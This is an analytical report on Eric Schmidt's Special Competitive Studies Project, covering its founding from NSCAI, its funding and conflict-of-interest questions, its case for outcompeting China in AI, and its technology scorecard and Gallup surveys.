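# Eric Schmidt, Ylli Bajraktari and the Special Competitive Studies Project

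## How SCSP was founded, who leads it and who pays for it

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a nonprofit policy organisation in Arlington, Virginia. It studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect the strength of the United States, especially relative to China, and makes recommendations to the American government. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, founded it in October 2021, and his family's foundation pays for it. Ylli Bajraktari, a former Pentagon and White House official, is its chief executive. SCSP's website says it aims to prepare the country to win a "techno-economic competition" by 2030, which it treats as the end of the critical period.

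### The government commission behind it

SCSP continues the work of a temporary public body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress set up NSCAI in 2018 and asked it how the country should develop AI, machine learning and related technologies to meet its security and defence needs. Schmidt chaired the commission, and Bajraktari ran its staff as executive director.

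In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in an age of AI, and that China could overtake it as the leading AI power. The commission wanted the government to hire and train many more technical people, use AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies, bring advanced chip manufacturing back to the United States, work with allies to keep China from getting chipmaking equipment, and spend far more on research.

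Parts of this soon reached Congress. The privacy group EPIC, a critic of the report, noted that NSCAI had boasted on Twitter about how quickly its recommendations affected legislation. The best-documented case is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, published by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, traces the act's history. When the Senate took up an earlier version in 2021, Senator Michael Bennet said his amendments drew on NSCAI's recommendations. The final act provided $52 billion for the domestic chip industry, a 25% tax credit for chipmakers' capital investment, and authority to spend $10 billion on regional technology hubs.

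NSCAI deserves only part of the credit for the law. Schmidt told Nikkei Asia in July 2021 that the commission had "played a big role" in getting the bill through the Senate. But Senator Chuck Schumer had announced a first draft in 2019, well before the commission's final report, so the commission was helping a bill that already had powerful sponsors. Schumer also said he had received input from Schmidt on that draft, so Schmidt's personal influence on the law predates the commission's final recommendations.

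### A private successor on a Cold War model

NSCAI closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later, Schmidt announced its private successor in SCSP's press release *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). SCSP was to study other technologies as well as AI, and issues beyond national security.

Much of the commission's staff moved to SCSP. In December 2025 SCSP's website named 23 staff members below the chief executive, and 14 of them had worked for NSCAI, according to their biographies. These 14 included the chief operating officer, the chief of staff, the legal director and the head of communications. SCSP had 30 full-time staff in late 2023, and an undated public count gives 52, but growth is hard to measure because the two figures may not cover the same kinds of worker.

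Schmidt modelled SCSP on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller started in 1956 with money from his family's fund. Rockefeller hired Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, to direct it. Panels of prominent people each wrote a report on one area of national policy, such as defence or the economy. The defence panel's report came out early, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. It called for a large arms build-up to counter what the panel took to be Soviet military superiority, and President Eisenhower adopted many of its main recommendations in January 1958.

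Rockefeller's project was an attractive model. It was privately financed and had no official standing, but it changed government policy within months because its proposals were ready when a shock arrived. Kissinger, by then 98, endorsed the new venture in the press release and called 2021 "a similar historical moment". SCSP also copied the project's structure, with six panels: Foreign Policy, Intelligence, Defense, Economy, Society, and Future Technology Platforms. Rockefeller's project ended in 1960, after four years, while SCSP is in its sixth year and still adding work. In 2026 it was running two commissions of its own, on robotics in manufacturing and on quantum technology.

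Four national security figures sit on SCSP's board of advisers. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, led NSCAI with Schmidt. Michèle Flournoy was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, Nadia Schadlow was a deputy national security adviser, and Mac Thornberry chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Between them, they have served both parties. A longer list of current and former expert advisers includes Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the technology investors Ben Horowitz and Reid Hoffman.

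### Schmidt and Bajraktari

Schmidt joined Google in 2001, when it was still a start-up, and spent ten years as its chief executive before serving as executive chairman and technical adviser. He began working on defence policy around 2016, when Defense Secretary Ash Carter asked him to join the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outsiders who advise the Pentagon on technology. Two years later he was invited to chair NSCAI. In SCSP's launch announcement, Schmidt said that both jobs had convinced him the country must "think, organize and compete in significantly new ways". He also recalled that federal science and defence agencies had helped pay for his graduate work in computer science, which may explain why he argues for public spending on research.

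Bajraktari was a career national security official. He was born in Kosovo, emigrated to the United States after the war there and joined the Department of Defense in 2010. He worked as country director for Afghanistan and then for India, as special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and in several posts under Robert Work, who now advises him at SCSP. During the first Trump administration he was chief of staff to the national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, and left when McMaster did. He ran NSCAI's staff from 2019 to 2021.

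Schmidt was SCSP's chair until at least December 2025 and probably still is, though one later article calls him its former chair. He was active in the role in the early years. In November 2023 SCSP (2023) reported that he had chaired the last of that year's quarterly meetings of the board of advisers. Goldman (2025), in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, described him in June 2025 as cofounder and chair, and SCSP's own website still named him as chair that December. The article that calls him the former chair, *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), appeared on the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in June 2026. Its writer also described that year's AI+ Expo, SCSP's annual exhibition, as the second, though SCSP had already held it in 2024 and 2025. The writer may have confused SCSP with NSCAI, which Schmidt did once chair. Schmidt has since taken on other duties, including the chairmanship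 of Caltech's board of trustees, which he began on 31 October according to *Dr. Eric Schmidt Elected as Chair of the Board of Trustees* (2026), but this does not indicate that he stopped chairing SCSP.

### The money and the legal form

SCSP is a subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, and both are private foundations. Under US tax law, a private foundation is a charity that is typically funded by one person, family or company, while a public charity must have a broader base of support.

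The accounts of SCSP and the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation are hard to separate. The Fund's tax filing for 2021, *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), lists SCSP's costs among the Fund's own charitable activities, not as a grant to an outside body, and lists Bajraktari with the Fund's officers. It puts the cost at $2,046,073, for a year in which SCSP existed for only three months. Granted AI, a website that compiles data on foundations, gives an undated full-year figure of $13.4 million. This figure is almost certainly for 2022, because the salary the site gives for Bajraktari matches that year's return, and Intellispect, a similar site, assigns the same list of programmes to the 2022 tax year. If so, SCSP accounted for about 7% of the Fund's $186 million in expenses.

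The public summaries for later years contain no separate line for SCSP, only the salaries of its senior people, which are large for a policy institute. According to the filings collected in ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, Bajraktari earned $579,500 in 2022. In 2023 the Fund's five best-paid employees below officer level all worked for SCSP. Bajraktari's pay from the Fund stopped in May 2023, and for 2024 the Fund listed him as SCSP's chief executive with a salary of zero. He has stayed in the job, so somebody else presumably pays him, but the filings do not show who.

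Most of the money comes from the Schmidts. The Fund names Eric and Wendy Schmidt as major contributors. It received $359 million in contributions in 2021 and $255 million in 2024, when it held assets of $1.59 billion. A little comes from other sources, including $2 million that the Mastercard Impact Fund gave the Fund in 2023, and sponsors help pay for the AI+ Expo.

Under this arrangement, SCSP does not have to win government contracts or please many corporate donors, unlike many Washington think tanks, but it depends on one couple. Eric and Wendy Schmidt were the only directors the Fund listed in 2024, and he was also its president. The well-known people on SCSP's board are advisers. They can offer their judgement and reputation, but nothing in the filings gives them control of the budget. If they disagreed with Eric Schmidt about SCSP's direction, he would have more power than they would.

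The legal form also limits how SCSP can approach Congress. Federal law heavily taxes money that private foundations spend on lobbying, with an exception for nonpartisan analysis. The Fund declared in its 2021 return that it had made no attempt to influence legislation. SCSP employs two senior directors of government affairs, who may inform lawmakers but not ask them for votes, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell the two apart. The restriction applies to the foundation's money, so Schmidt remains free to lobby as a private citizen.

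### Schmidt's investments

The most serious criticism of SCSP concerns its founder's other interests. In October 2022 Eamon Javers of CNBC reported that Schmidt had helped to write AI laws in Washington without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, a trade-press summary of another outlet's reporting, puts his total at no fewer than 57 AI investments, but that includes investments by funds in which he only held a stake and may have had no say over what the managers bought.

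Rules did apply to Schmidt at the time, because NSCAI and the Defense Innovation Board both came under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside advisers to federal agencies. Two months after the CNBC story, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) reminded Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in a letter that the Act made him responsible for having members' interests checked against conflict-of-interest law. The department classes such members as special government employees. Her office added in the accompanying press release, *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (2022), that ethics laws forbid them to take part "personally and substantially" in matters that bear on their own finances.

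A spokesperson for Schmidt told the Tech Transparency Project in 2023 that he had volunteered his time under administrations of both parties and had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements". This does not contradict CNBC's reporting, because part-time officials of this kind normally file their financial disclosures in confidence. Schmidt could have told the government everything it asked for while the public saw none of it. Warren's letter contained questions for the Pentagon, not a finding that he had broken the law.

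The Tech Transparency Project described how the CHIPS Act might have benefited investments linked to Schmidt. It found that the Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in several chipmakers, including Nvidia, Micron and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Tomorrow Ventures, an investment firm Schmidt founded, held nearly a million shares in another, Navitas. In July 2022, Schmidt urged the act's passage in a letter to the Wall Street Journal without mentioning that he stood to gain. Less than three weeks after President Biden signed it, Steel Perlot, a company Schmidt chaired, joined a $4 million funding round for a chip start-up.

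Tomorrow Ventures and Steel Perlot are businesses, but gains on a charitable foundation's shares stay with the foundation. The group also emphasised America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investment fund with close ties to Schmidt and with Flournoy on its board, and portrayed it as preparing to collect public money. A spokesperson for the fund replied that it had neither applied for nor received any money under the act. There is therefore good evidence that Schmidt had a motive, but little that he profited from this particular law. His stake in defence policy has since grown, because he has gone into making military drones and SCSP's defence panel advises on that technology.

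The government rules that applied to NSCAI's work also no longer apply now that SCSP does it. EPIC calls SCSP a "privatized version" of the commission, which is fair on this point. Angela Ponmakha, now SCSP's chief of staff, made sure that NSCAI complied with the Advisory Committee Act. No law requires anyone to do that job at SCSP, and Schmidt can shape its recommendations on AI, chips and defence without a government lawyer first comparing them with his investments.

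The financial records establish that Schmidt would probably gain if Washington took much of SCSP's advice. They cannot establish that he gives the advice for that reason, and some are evidence against it. The Tech Transparency Project reported in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* that his private foundation made a $17 million investment in 2019 that tied him to Chinese AI, while he was publicly warning about China's use of the technology. If that investment depended on Chinese AI doing well, he was arguing against his own financial interest. He has so many investments that almost any policy would help some and hurt others.

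Proving a motive would not show whether the advice is sound. Whether China is catching up in chips and whether subsidies are a good response have to be judged from evidence about factories, engineers and prices, whoever owns Navitas shares. The funding is more likely to affect which subjects SCSP studies. An organisation funded by a technology investor, with other technology investors among its advisers, can be honest in every report and still spend most of its effort on how to build and buy technology faster. EPIC complained of this imbalance in federal policy at large, saying that money was going into the spread of untested AI systems and too little into oversight and civil rights.

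## The reports' case for adopting AI quickly to outcompete China

In all its main reports, SCSP argues that technology decides how powerful a country is, that the years to 2030 will settle who leads in it for a long time afterwards, and that China is close enough to win. It concludes that the United States must build new technology faster, and that American companies, the government and allies must start using it sooner. In the introduction to its 2024 report, SCSP wrote that its staff had believed in the importance of AI and of technological rivalry with China since their time at NSCAI, and that later events had strengthened their conviction. Since 2022, the emphasis of the reports has moved from inventing technology to getting people to use it.

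### Innovation power

The claim that technology decides national strength rests on what Schmidt calls innovation power. In an essay of that name in Foreign Affairs in early 2023, he defined it as the ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technologies. He argued that it strengthens a country's military through better weapons, its economy through products and standards that other countries depend on, and its appeal through research that people admire. He expected it to decide the competition between the United States and China.

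Schmidt also argued that a lead should grow, because innovation makes further innovation easier. AI is the clearest example, since it speeds up scientific research, including research on AI, and so gives the leading country better tools for extending its lead. SCSP's case for urgency depends heavily on this argument. If leads compound, a year's delay sets the United States back by more than a year. There is less reason to hurry if rivals can easily copy advances, because much of the lead then disappears.

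His main example was Ukraine. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the Ukrainian government moved critical data to the cloud, turned a public-services app into a tool for reporting Russian troops, and kept its communications running with Starlink satellites. Ukraine had invented little of this technology, so the example is good evidence for adopting and adapting what already exists. It is weaker evidence that technology decides the outcome of a war, because the fighting also depended on artillery shells, soldiers and foreign money.

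### The reports of 2022 and 2024

Schmidt and Bajraktari warned in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2022 that America could lose the technology contest with China. The same month they published SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), which was meant to set an agenda for Congress and the administration and improve America's position by 2025. In the press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022), SCSP's adviser Nadia Schadlow called China America's "most threatening military rival" and its main opponent in ideology, trade and technology.

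SCSP also described what losing to China would look like, and repeated the description two years later in *What Does Winning Look Like?*, a chapter of its next report. In this scenario, China would dominate the future economy and capture the trillions of dollars generated by the next wave of technologies. Its technology would spread worldwide, and authoritarianism would gain ground. Describing these outcomes doesn't show how likely they are.

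To avoid this, SCSP listed six challenges in *A Competitiveness Agenda*. Three concerned innovation: finding and speeding up promising breakthroughs, turning technology into economic power through an industrial strategy, and governing technology in a way that accounts for risks and keeps public confidence. The other three covered foreign policy, defence and intelligence.

The best-supported part of the 2022 case is the size of China's economy. SCSP called China a larger and more powerful rival than the Soviet Union in the chapter *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage*. China's economy was then about 70% of the size of America's at market exchange rates, while the Soviet economy probably peaked at around half. An economy that large makes China a capable competitor, but it doesn't mean the next few years will be decisive.

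SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (May 2024) was more hopeful. The press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases A Vision for Competitiveness*, described its message as "strategic confidence". SCSP wanted the United States to strengthen its alliances, rebuild military deterrence and organise for the arrival of more powerful AI. According to NewsUSA's *New Report Outlines a Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), SCSP expected six technologies to determine national power, and listed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, first.

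SCSP was early in bringing this idea to a policy audience. A review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, compared the report with *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner about a coming race to superhuman AI. The essay came out a month after the report. The reviewer concluded that fairly mainstream policy circles in Washington were already moving in the same direction.

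SCSP modelled the 2024 report on NSC-68, a secret 1950 government paper that argued for a large military build-up against the Soviet Union. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later wrote that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into making a decision and carrying it out. The 2024 report is also advocacy. Its facts may all be correct, but SCSP chose them to make officials act, so readers have to look elsewhere for evidence on the other side.

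The deadlines are also hard to test. In 2022 SCSP said the United States could be on "a winning path" by the middle of the decade if it solved the six challenges. In 2024 it said success between 2025 and 2030 was critical. The middle of the decade has passed, but "a winning path" is too vague to judge whether the country is on one.

### *The Open Frontier* and the spread of American AI

In October 2026 SCSP published a staff memo, *The Open Frontier: How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race*. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use. According to NewsUSA's sponsored summary, *American AI Models Must Become the Global Default*, the memo's main claim is that America's technological lead matters only if governments, companies and developers choose American AI by default.

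The memo is mostly about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify because their developers publish the trained parameters. Leading American laboratories mostly sell access to their models through subscriptions and managed platforms. Chinese laboratories offer capable, low-cost models for anyone to download, and SCSP says this has measurably shifted developers towards Chinese models.

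SCSP cites Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, as a warning. By SCSP's account, the United States led the world in wireless research, but Huawei connected much of the globe because it offered lower prices, better financing and faster installation. SCSP thinks China is now doing the same with AI, and that keeping its models open helps because more people adopt them.

SCSP proposes building up American open models by giving their developers more access to computing power, capital and shared infrastructure, and by supporting the researchers and start-ups that build on their work. It also wants funding for tools that test whether a model works for a given purpose, and for sharing examples of successful use along with their costs and results. It says regulation should depend on what a model can do and how people use it, not simply on whether its weights are public.

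There is good evidence that Chinese open models are popular. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO* that they made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models. Downloads are a weaker measure of AI use as a whole, because they exclude the closed models that American companies sell, and one developer may download a model many times without using it. Munga (2026) found in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers treat the choice of model as a practical question of affordability, access and control. This supports SCSP's view that a somewhat better American model can lose to a cheaper Chinese one.

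Diffusion may also help China improve its technology. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said in *Two Loops* (2026) that cheap open models let Chinese companies put AI into factories, logistics networks and robots. It said this use strengthens China's manufacturing base, which makes further deployment easier. If the commission is right, America's lead in AI models may not be enough to hold off Chinese industry.

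The comparison with Huawei is less convincing. A September 2026 article in Lawfare noted that the comparison was already shaping American policy, and questioned whether officials were interpreting it correctly. China had spent two decades making expensive network equipment affordable, partly through state credit for Huawei's customers. Nobody needs such a loan to download an open model, although running one still takes computers and electricity. The United States also had no large maker of mobile network equipment left by the time Huawei dominated the market, but it has several of the world's strongest AI companies.

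The risks of open models also make SCSP's advice on regulation harder to follow. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government institute's finding that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Users can remove the safeguards from open models, and a developer cannot recall the copies after someone discovers a dangerous ability. Rules based on a model's capabilities would therefore have to work mainly before its release.

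SCSP applied similar reasoning to robotics in the same month. Its robotics commission published a preliminary report alongside an event on how the United States could turn advances in AI and robotics into industrial capacity. SCSP rates China well ahead in manufacturing robotics overall but gives the United States a narrow lead in cutting-edge research. By these ratings, more American inventions alone would not close the gap, because the country is short of factories, suppliers and trained workers.

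### The numbers behind one recommendation

NSCAI proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. SCSP added a broader target of raising all federal research and development spending to 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) by 2030. It repeated both figures in July 2026 in its *Response to the Office of Management and Budget's Proposed Rule* (2026), where it said that federal spending on AI research was still well below the level NSCAI had proposed.

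The American economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so 1% is about $300 billion. The government has recently spent roughly $200 billion a year on research and development, so SCSP is asking for an increase of about half, and more by 2030 if the economy grows. NSCAI's $32 billion for AI would be about a tenth of the new total.

SCSP's evidence for the increase is weaker than it looks. It says that federal support has declined relative to the size of the economy, but it cites the federal share of all American research spending, which fell by nearly a third between 2010 and 2019. Much of that fall happened because companies spent more. Federal research spending also shrank relative to GDP, but by less.

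SCSP also notes that China's total research spending rose by more than 10% in 2022, to about $421 billion. The American total that year was close to $900 billion, although the gap is much smaller after adjusting for China's lower prices. The figures are old for a document of July 2026, and SCSP links them to its own *Platforms Panel Interim Panel Report* (2023). They show that China is investing heavily, but not that 1% of GDP is the right amount for the United States to spend.

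The July 2026 document opposed parts of a rule that the White House budget office had proposed for federal grants. Under the rule, senior political appointees would review discretionary awards before agencies issued them, to check whether they advanced the president's priorities. Scientific reviewers' opinions would be only advisory. Agencies could also end a grant that no longer suited their priorities, generally without a hearing or an appeal.

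SCSP accepted that officials should oversee public money, but it wanted scientific merit to remain the main basis for choosing projects. Under its proposal, appointees who overruled reviewers would have to explain why in writing, and agencies could not cancel competitively awarded research grants solely because political priorities had changed. SCSP argued that stopping a project midway can destroy data, specimens and teams that refunding the costs does not replace, and that private investors may hold back if they expect federal support to disappear.

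This is one of SCSP's stronger arguments, because it depends on how laboratories work and would hold even if China were not a rival. The document is also a sign of SCSP's independence, since it publicly opposed a White House whose help SCSP needs for most of its programme.

### How Schmidt's view of the race has changed

Schmidt used to think that China was one or two years behind America in AI, but later put the gap at about six months. His view was already shifting in December 2024, when he told ABC's *This Week* that China had caught up remarkably over the previous six months. In *America and China*, a November 2026 article in the Hoover Institution's magazine *Freedom Frequency*, the writer Dan Wang similarly put American laboratories six to nine months ahead.

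Schmidt has also said that export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China, were starting to fail. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, argued that such controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. But Wang estimates that the United States still has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. The controls may therefore have failed to keep Chinese models far behind but still limit how many people China can serve with AI and how many experiments its researchers can run.

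In August 2025 Schmidt and Selina Xu, who works on China and AI policy in his office, published an essay in the New York Times about Silicon Valley's fixation on superhuman AI. They were unsure how soon such systems would arrive, and worried that companies were neglecting useful things that AI could already do. They wrote that China was concentrating on those uses. The essay's emphasis differed from that of SCSP's 2024 report, which had put artificial general intelligence first among the technologies that matter, and it anticipated the argument of *The Open Frontier*.

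Schmidt's worry about Chinese open models follows from this. On a podcast in late 2025, he warned that countries without much money would end up using Chinese models because they were free. In October 2026 he said that China is not an enemy. This is compatible with SCSP's programme, since a person can want to beat a competitor without regarding it as an enemy. But it is very different from Schadlow's description of China in 2022, and SCSP was still calling China a rising authoritarian challenger in July 2026.

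### Whether there is a single race to win

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden, argued in "The Myth of the AI Race", published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, that neither the United States nor China can achieve true technological dominance. SCSP's best reply is that a country can gain a great deal without dominating. If most of the world's hospitals, ministries and factories run on American models, American companies earn the revenue and have more say over technical standards. This reply is reasonable, but it supports a more modest goal than making American AI the "global default".

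Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes several kinds of competition that are all called a "race." A race to top a benchmark has a finish line, but the lead changes often and brings no lasting advantage. Platforms compete indefinitely, and several can succeed at once if enough people build on them. *The Open Frontier* partly accepts this point, because SCSP now measures success by adoption. But it still describes the competition as one to be won or lost, which fits poorly with a market where a Kenyan company might use an American model for one task and a Chinese model for another.

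In August 2026 the research firm Rhodium Group argued in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that China had turned to cheap open models largely because export controls limited its other options. China can combine those models with its strengths in wireless networks and device manufacturing to become the default supplier of AI for factories and connected machines, especially in developing countries. A better supply of American open models would not match that combination. SCSP can cite its robotics commission as evidence that it has seen the problem, but it needs to explain how the United States would build the hardware at a competitive price. It should also address the possibility that the export controls it has long favoured helped create this competitor.

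Other critics doubt that the United States' problem is a lack of speed. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that success will depend on safety and public trust, and that China may already be years ahead in using AI at scale. SCSP made public confidence part of its agenda in 2022, so it can fairly say that it wants adoption to be trustworthy as well as fast. China's lead in deployment is also uncertain. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found that measures of diffusion conflict, and cited a McKinsey survey in which North America and Greater China were level in commercial uses of AI. Many American companies now use Chinese open models, which makes comparison even harder because adoption in one country can count as a success for both.

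The premise with the least support is that the contest will be settled by 2030. Other researchers can check SCSP's claims about China's spending and industrial strengths, but the date is a forecast that depends on early choices being hard to reverse. Replacing Huawei's equipment was slow, and the American programme to remove it cost billions of dollars. A company can often replace one AI model with another much more cheaply, although the cost rises once it has adapted the model to its own data and trained its staff to use it. SCSP would make a stronger case for hurrying if it showed how high those costs are and how quickly they grow.

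## The technology scorecard, the Gallup surveys and the AI+ Expo

Whether China is close to winning depends partly on things researchers can count, such as factories, patents and trained engineers, and SCSP has done some of the counting itself. In 2022 its staff compared the United States with China in twelve technologies, and they updated the comparison in 2025. They have since introduced the SCSP Tech Scorecard, which follows a standard procedure. SCSP's *State of Competition* (2026) gives results for five technologies so far: robotics, autonomous vehicles, quantum technology, biotechnology and small modular reactors, a compact type of nuclear power plant. The older comparisons used a different method, so a change of leader since 2025 may reflect only the new procedure.

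AI and computer chips are not among the five, so the scorecard doesn't yet help in judging who leads in AI, the technology SCSP cares about most. It is more useful for testing SCSP's newer argument that the United States invents well but builds and adopts too slowly.

### How SCSP scores a technology

SCSP rates each country in five categories. Innovation leadership covers research and the performance of the best systems. Industrial capacity is the ability to make the technology in large quantities, including control over the supplies it needs. Market ecosystem covers private investment and commercial success. Talent pipeline is the ability to train, attract and keep skilled people. National leverage is how well a government uses strategy, regulation and alliances to help its industry.

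Analysts first choose metrics that suit the technology. One metric for industrial capacity in robotics is the number of robots a country makes. They weight each metric High, Medium or Low by how well they think it reflects the state of the category, and lower the weight if the data are old or incomplete. Then they rate both countries on every metric from 1 (negligible) to 5 (dominant). A country's score for the category is the weighted average of its ratings, and the country with the higher score leads.

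In its methodology, SCSP does not say how much more a High metric counts than a Medium one, and this weighting can decide which country leads a category. Suppose a category has two metrics, with the United States one point ahead on the High metric and China two points ahead on the Medium one. The United States leads the category if High counts three times as much as Medium, but China leads if High counts one and a half times as much.

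SCSP gives less weight to metrics with poor data, and China publishes little about some of its most sensitive work, so the metrics that matter most to a defence planner may count least. SCSP acknowledges that it relies on open sources and that expert judgement introduces subjectivity. It tries to limit the bias by consulting several experts and having them judge one metric at a time.

The scorecard has no overall score. SCSP's staff name a leader by looking at how many categories each country leads and by how much. They say a single number would require assumptions about how much each category matters, but naming an overall leader requires the same assumptions, which they leave unstated.

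### Robotics and quantum technology

The results for robotics and quantum technology are almost mirror images.

| Category | Leader in manufacturing robotics | Leader in quantum technology |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation leadership | United States, narrowly | United States |
| Industrial capacity | China | United States |
| Market ecosystem | China | United States |
| Talent pipeline | China | United States |
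| National leverage | China | China |
| SCSP's overall judgement | China, decisively | United States, slightly |

SCSP's *The Robot Deficit* attributes the American lead in robotics innovation mainly to software, including simulation and the AI models that turn images and instructions into movement. China is catching up in hardware such as precision gears and motors, and has recently filed five times as many patents on humanoid robots as the United States.

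China is well ahead in the other categories. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, although it does only about 30% of the world's manufacturing. Installing so many robots lowers their cost and gives Chinese robot makers data for improving them. American companies import many of their components. These companies attract more venture capital than Chinese companies, but American investors prefer software, which has higher profit margins.

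China would still rank first under most changes to the categories. If SCSP dropped any one of them, China would still lead at least three of the remaining four. To put the United States first, SCSP would have to give innovation more weight than the other four categories combined, because the American lead in innovation is narrow and China's leads are large.

Some of the evidence only weakly supports the verdict. In the talent category, SCSP cites a forecast that 2.4 million American manufacturing jobs will go unfilled. That is a good reason to buy robots, but it is little help in judging which country has the better robot engineers. The scorecard also covers only the United States and China, although Japan and Germany make many industrial robots that American factories can buy. SCSP answers that China threatens the position of America's allies too.

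SCSP's *The Quantum Competition* (2026) has the United States leading in four of five categories, as many as China leads in robotics, yet calls the American lead "slight". Since the number of categories cannot explain why the two leads are described differently, SCSP's staff must be relying on the size of the gaps and on where they think each field is heading. They call the trend "contested" in all four categories that the United States leads.

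Some of the quantum figures are persuasive. American institutions' share of the most-cited papers has held steady at 35%, while China's has doubled to about 23%. American organisations had deployed between 39 and 73 quantum computers by 2025 and Chinese organisations about 15 to 18, so even the lowest American figure is more than twice the highest Chinese one. SCSP warns that China may have more machines than it reveals, and the count does not measure their quality.

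Other figures have less to do with quantum technology. American exports of lasers, excluding laser diodes, were worth $1.36 billion in 2024, about twice China's. But most lasers go into other products, and export figures exclude what Chinese factories sell at home. China awards over 50% more doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the United States, but mostly in fields other than quantum technology. SCSP also compares an estimated $15 billion of Chinese public spending by late 2024 with roughly $6 billion that the American government invested over seven years, though the two totals may cover different periods.

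How broadly SCSP defines a technology also affects the score. It scored quantum computing, networking, sensing and materials together because they depend on one another, so China's strength in networks partly offsets America's in computing. In robotics it scored only manufacturing. The United States might have done better if SCSP had included surgical robots, which American companies are good at making.

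National leverage is the most debatable category. SCSP gives China credit for its five-year plans and central coordination, which are not achievements in themselves. Where the plans have worked, the resulting factories and engineers already count in China's favour under industrial capacity and talent, so the same policy can be counted twice. SCSP also has a stake in this category, because low American marks for coordination support its continuing call for a White House technology council, which NSCAI first proposed. SCSP describes the scorecard as a trial run for that council.

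The choice of categories affects the overall verdict more when the two countries split them more evenly. In biotechnology, SCSP puts the United States ahead in innovation, commercialisation and talent, and sees China's strengths in manufacturing and state strategy. Someone who thought production mattered most could reasonably call that a tie. In small modular reactors, the United States leads in innovation, while China has more industrial capacity, a stronger workforce and more state backing. China is also turning designs into working reactors faster.

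SCSP finds the United States ahead in innovation in all five technologies and China better at production in most of them. This supports its view that more inventions will not be enough. The case for hurrying depends on an early lead lasting, which the scorecard cannot show. SCSP assumes this when it chooses what to score, giving priority to some technologies because it expects that whichever country dominates them first will keep its advantage.

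### What Americans told Gallup

Faster adoption also needs people who are willing to use AI. SCSP has worked with the polling company Gallup to find out what Americans think of AI. In the 2025 results, 98% of adults had seen or heard something about AI in the past year, but use, knowledge and trust were all low (Uchida, 2025, *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*).

Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) describes the next survey, which 3,152 adults answered online in June 2026. The share who called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI had risen from 60% to 68%, and use had grown significantly. Trust was low and had hardly changed. People had become less optimistic about AI's effect on the economy, productivity and jobs.

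With a sample this large, an eight-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Gallup asked people to rate their own knowledge, and they may have become more confident without being better informed. More than twice as many had asked an AI for help with the technology as had asked another person, so some of what they know comes from the products.

Two-thirds of Americans supported on-the-job training in AI skills. SCSP can fairly cite this as support for preparing workers, but not for spreading AI quickly, because workers who expect AI to threaten their jobs also have good reason to want training.

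The 2025 survey is more awkward for SCSP, which wants the country to move quickly on AI. Gallup found that Americans wanted their country to advance in AI, but majorities also favoured government regulation, testing by independent experts and development in cooperation with other countries. When asked to choose, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred speed. SCSP deserves credit for paying attention to public opinion and publishing results that complicate its case.

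Gallup said of its 2025 results that trust was closely tied to adoption and use. The 2026 results suggest a looser connection, at least in the short run, because use rose without any real change in trust. People may use a tool they distrust because it saves time or their employer expects it. SCSP could therefore get the adoption it wants without gaining people's trust, though distrustful users would probably be quicker to support restrictions if something went wrong.

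In 2026 Schmidt partly blamed the public's coolness toward AI on the industry, which he said markets the technology's benefits badly. If he is right, people should like AI more as they learn more about it. Between 2025 and 2026, Americans reported knowing more about AI and using it more, but they trusted it no more and expected less economic benefit from it. They may already understand it well enough. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work can also conclude that it will let their employer hire fewer people, and advertising would not necessarily change their mind.

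The surveys cannot settle this, because they compare averages in two different years. Gallup would have to follow the same people over time to see whether those who learned more about AI lost faith in it. People can also know how to use AI without knowing much about what it could do for medicine or science, and Schmidt could say this is where the marketing has failed.

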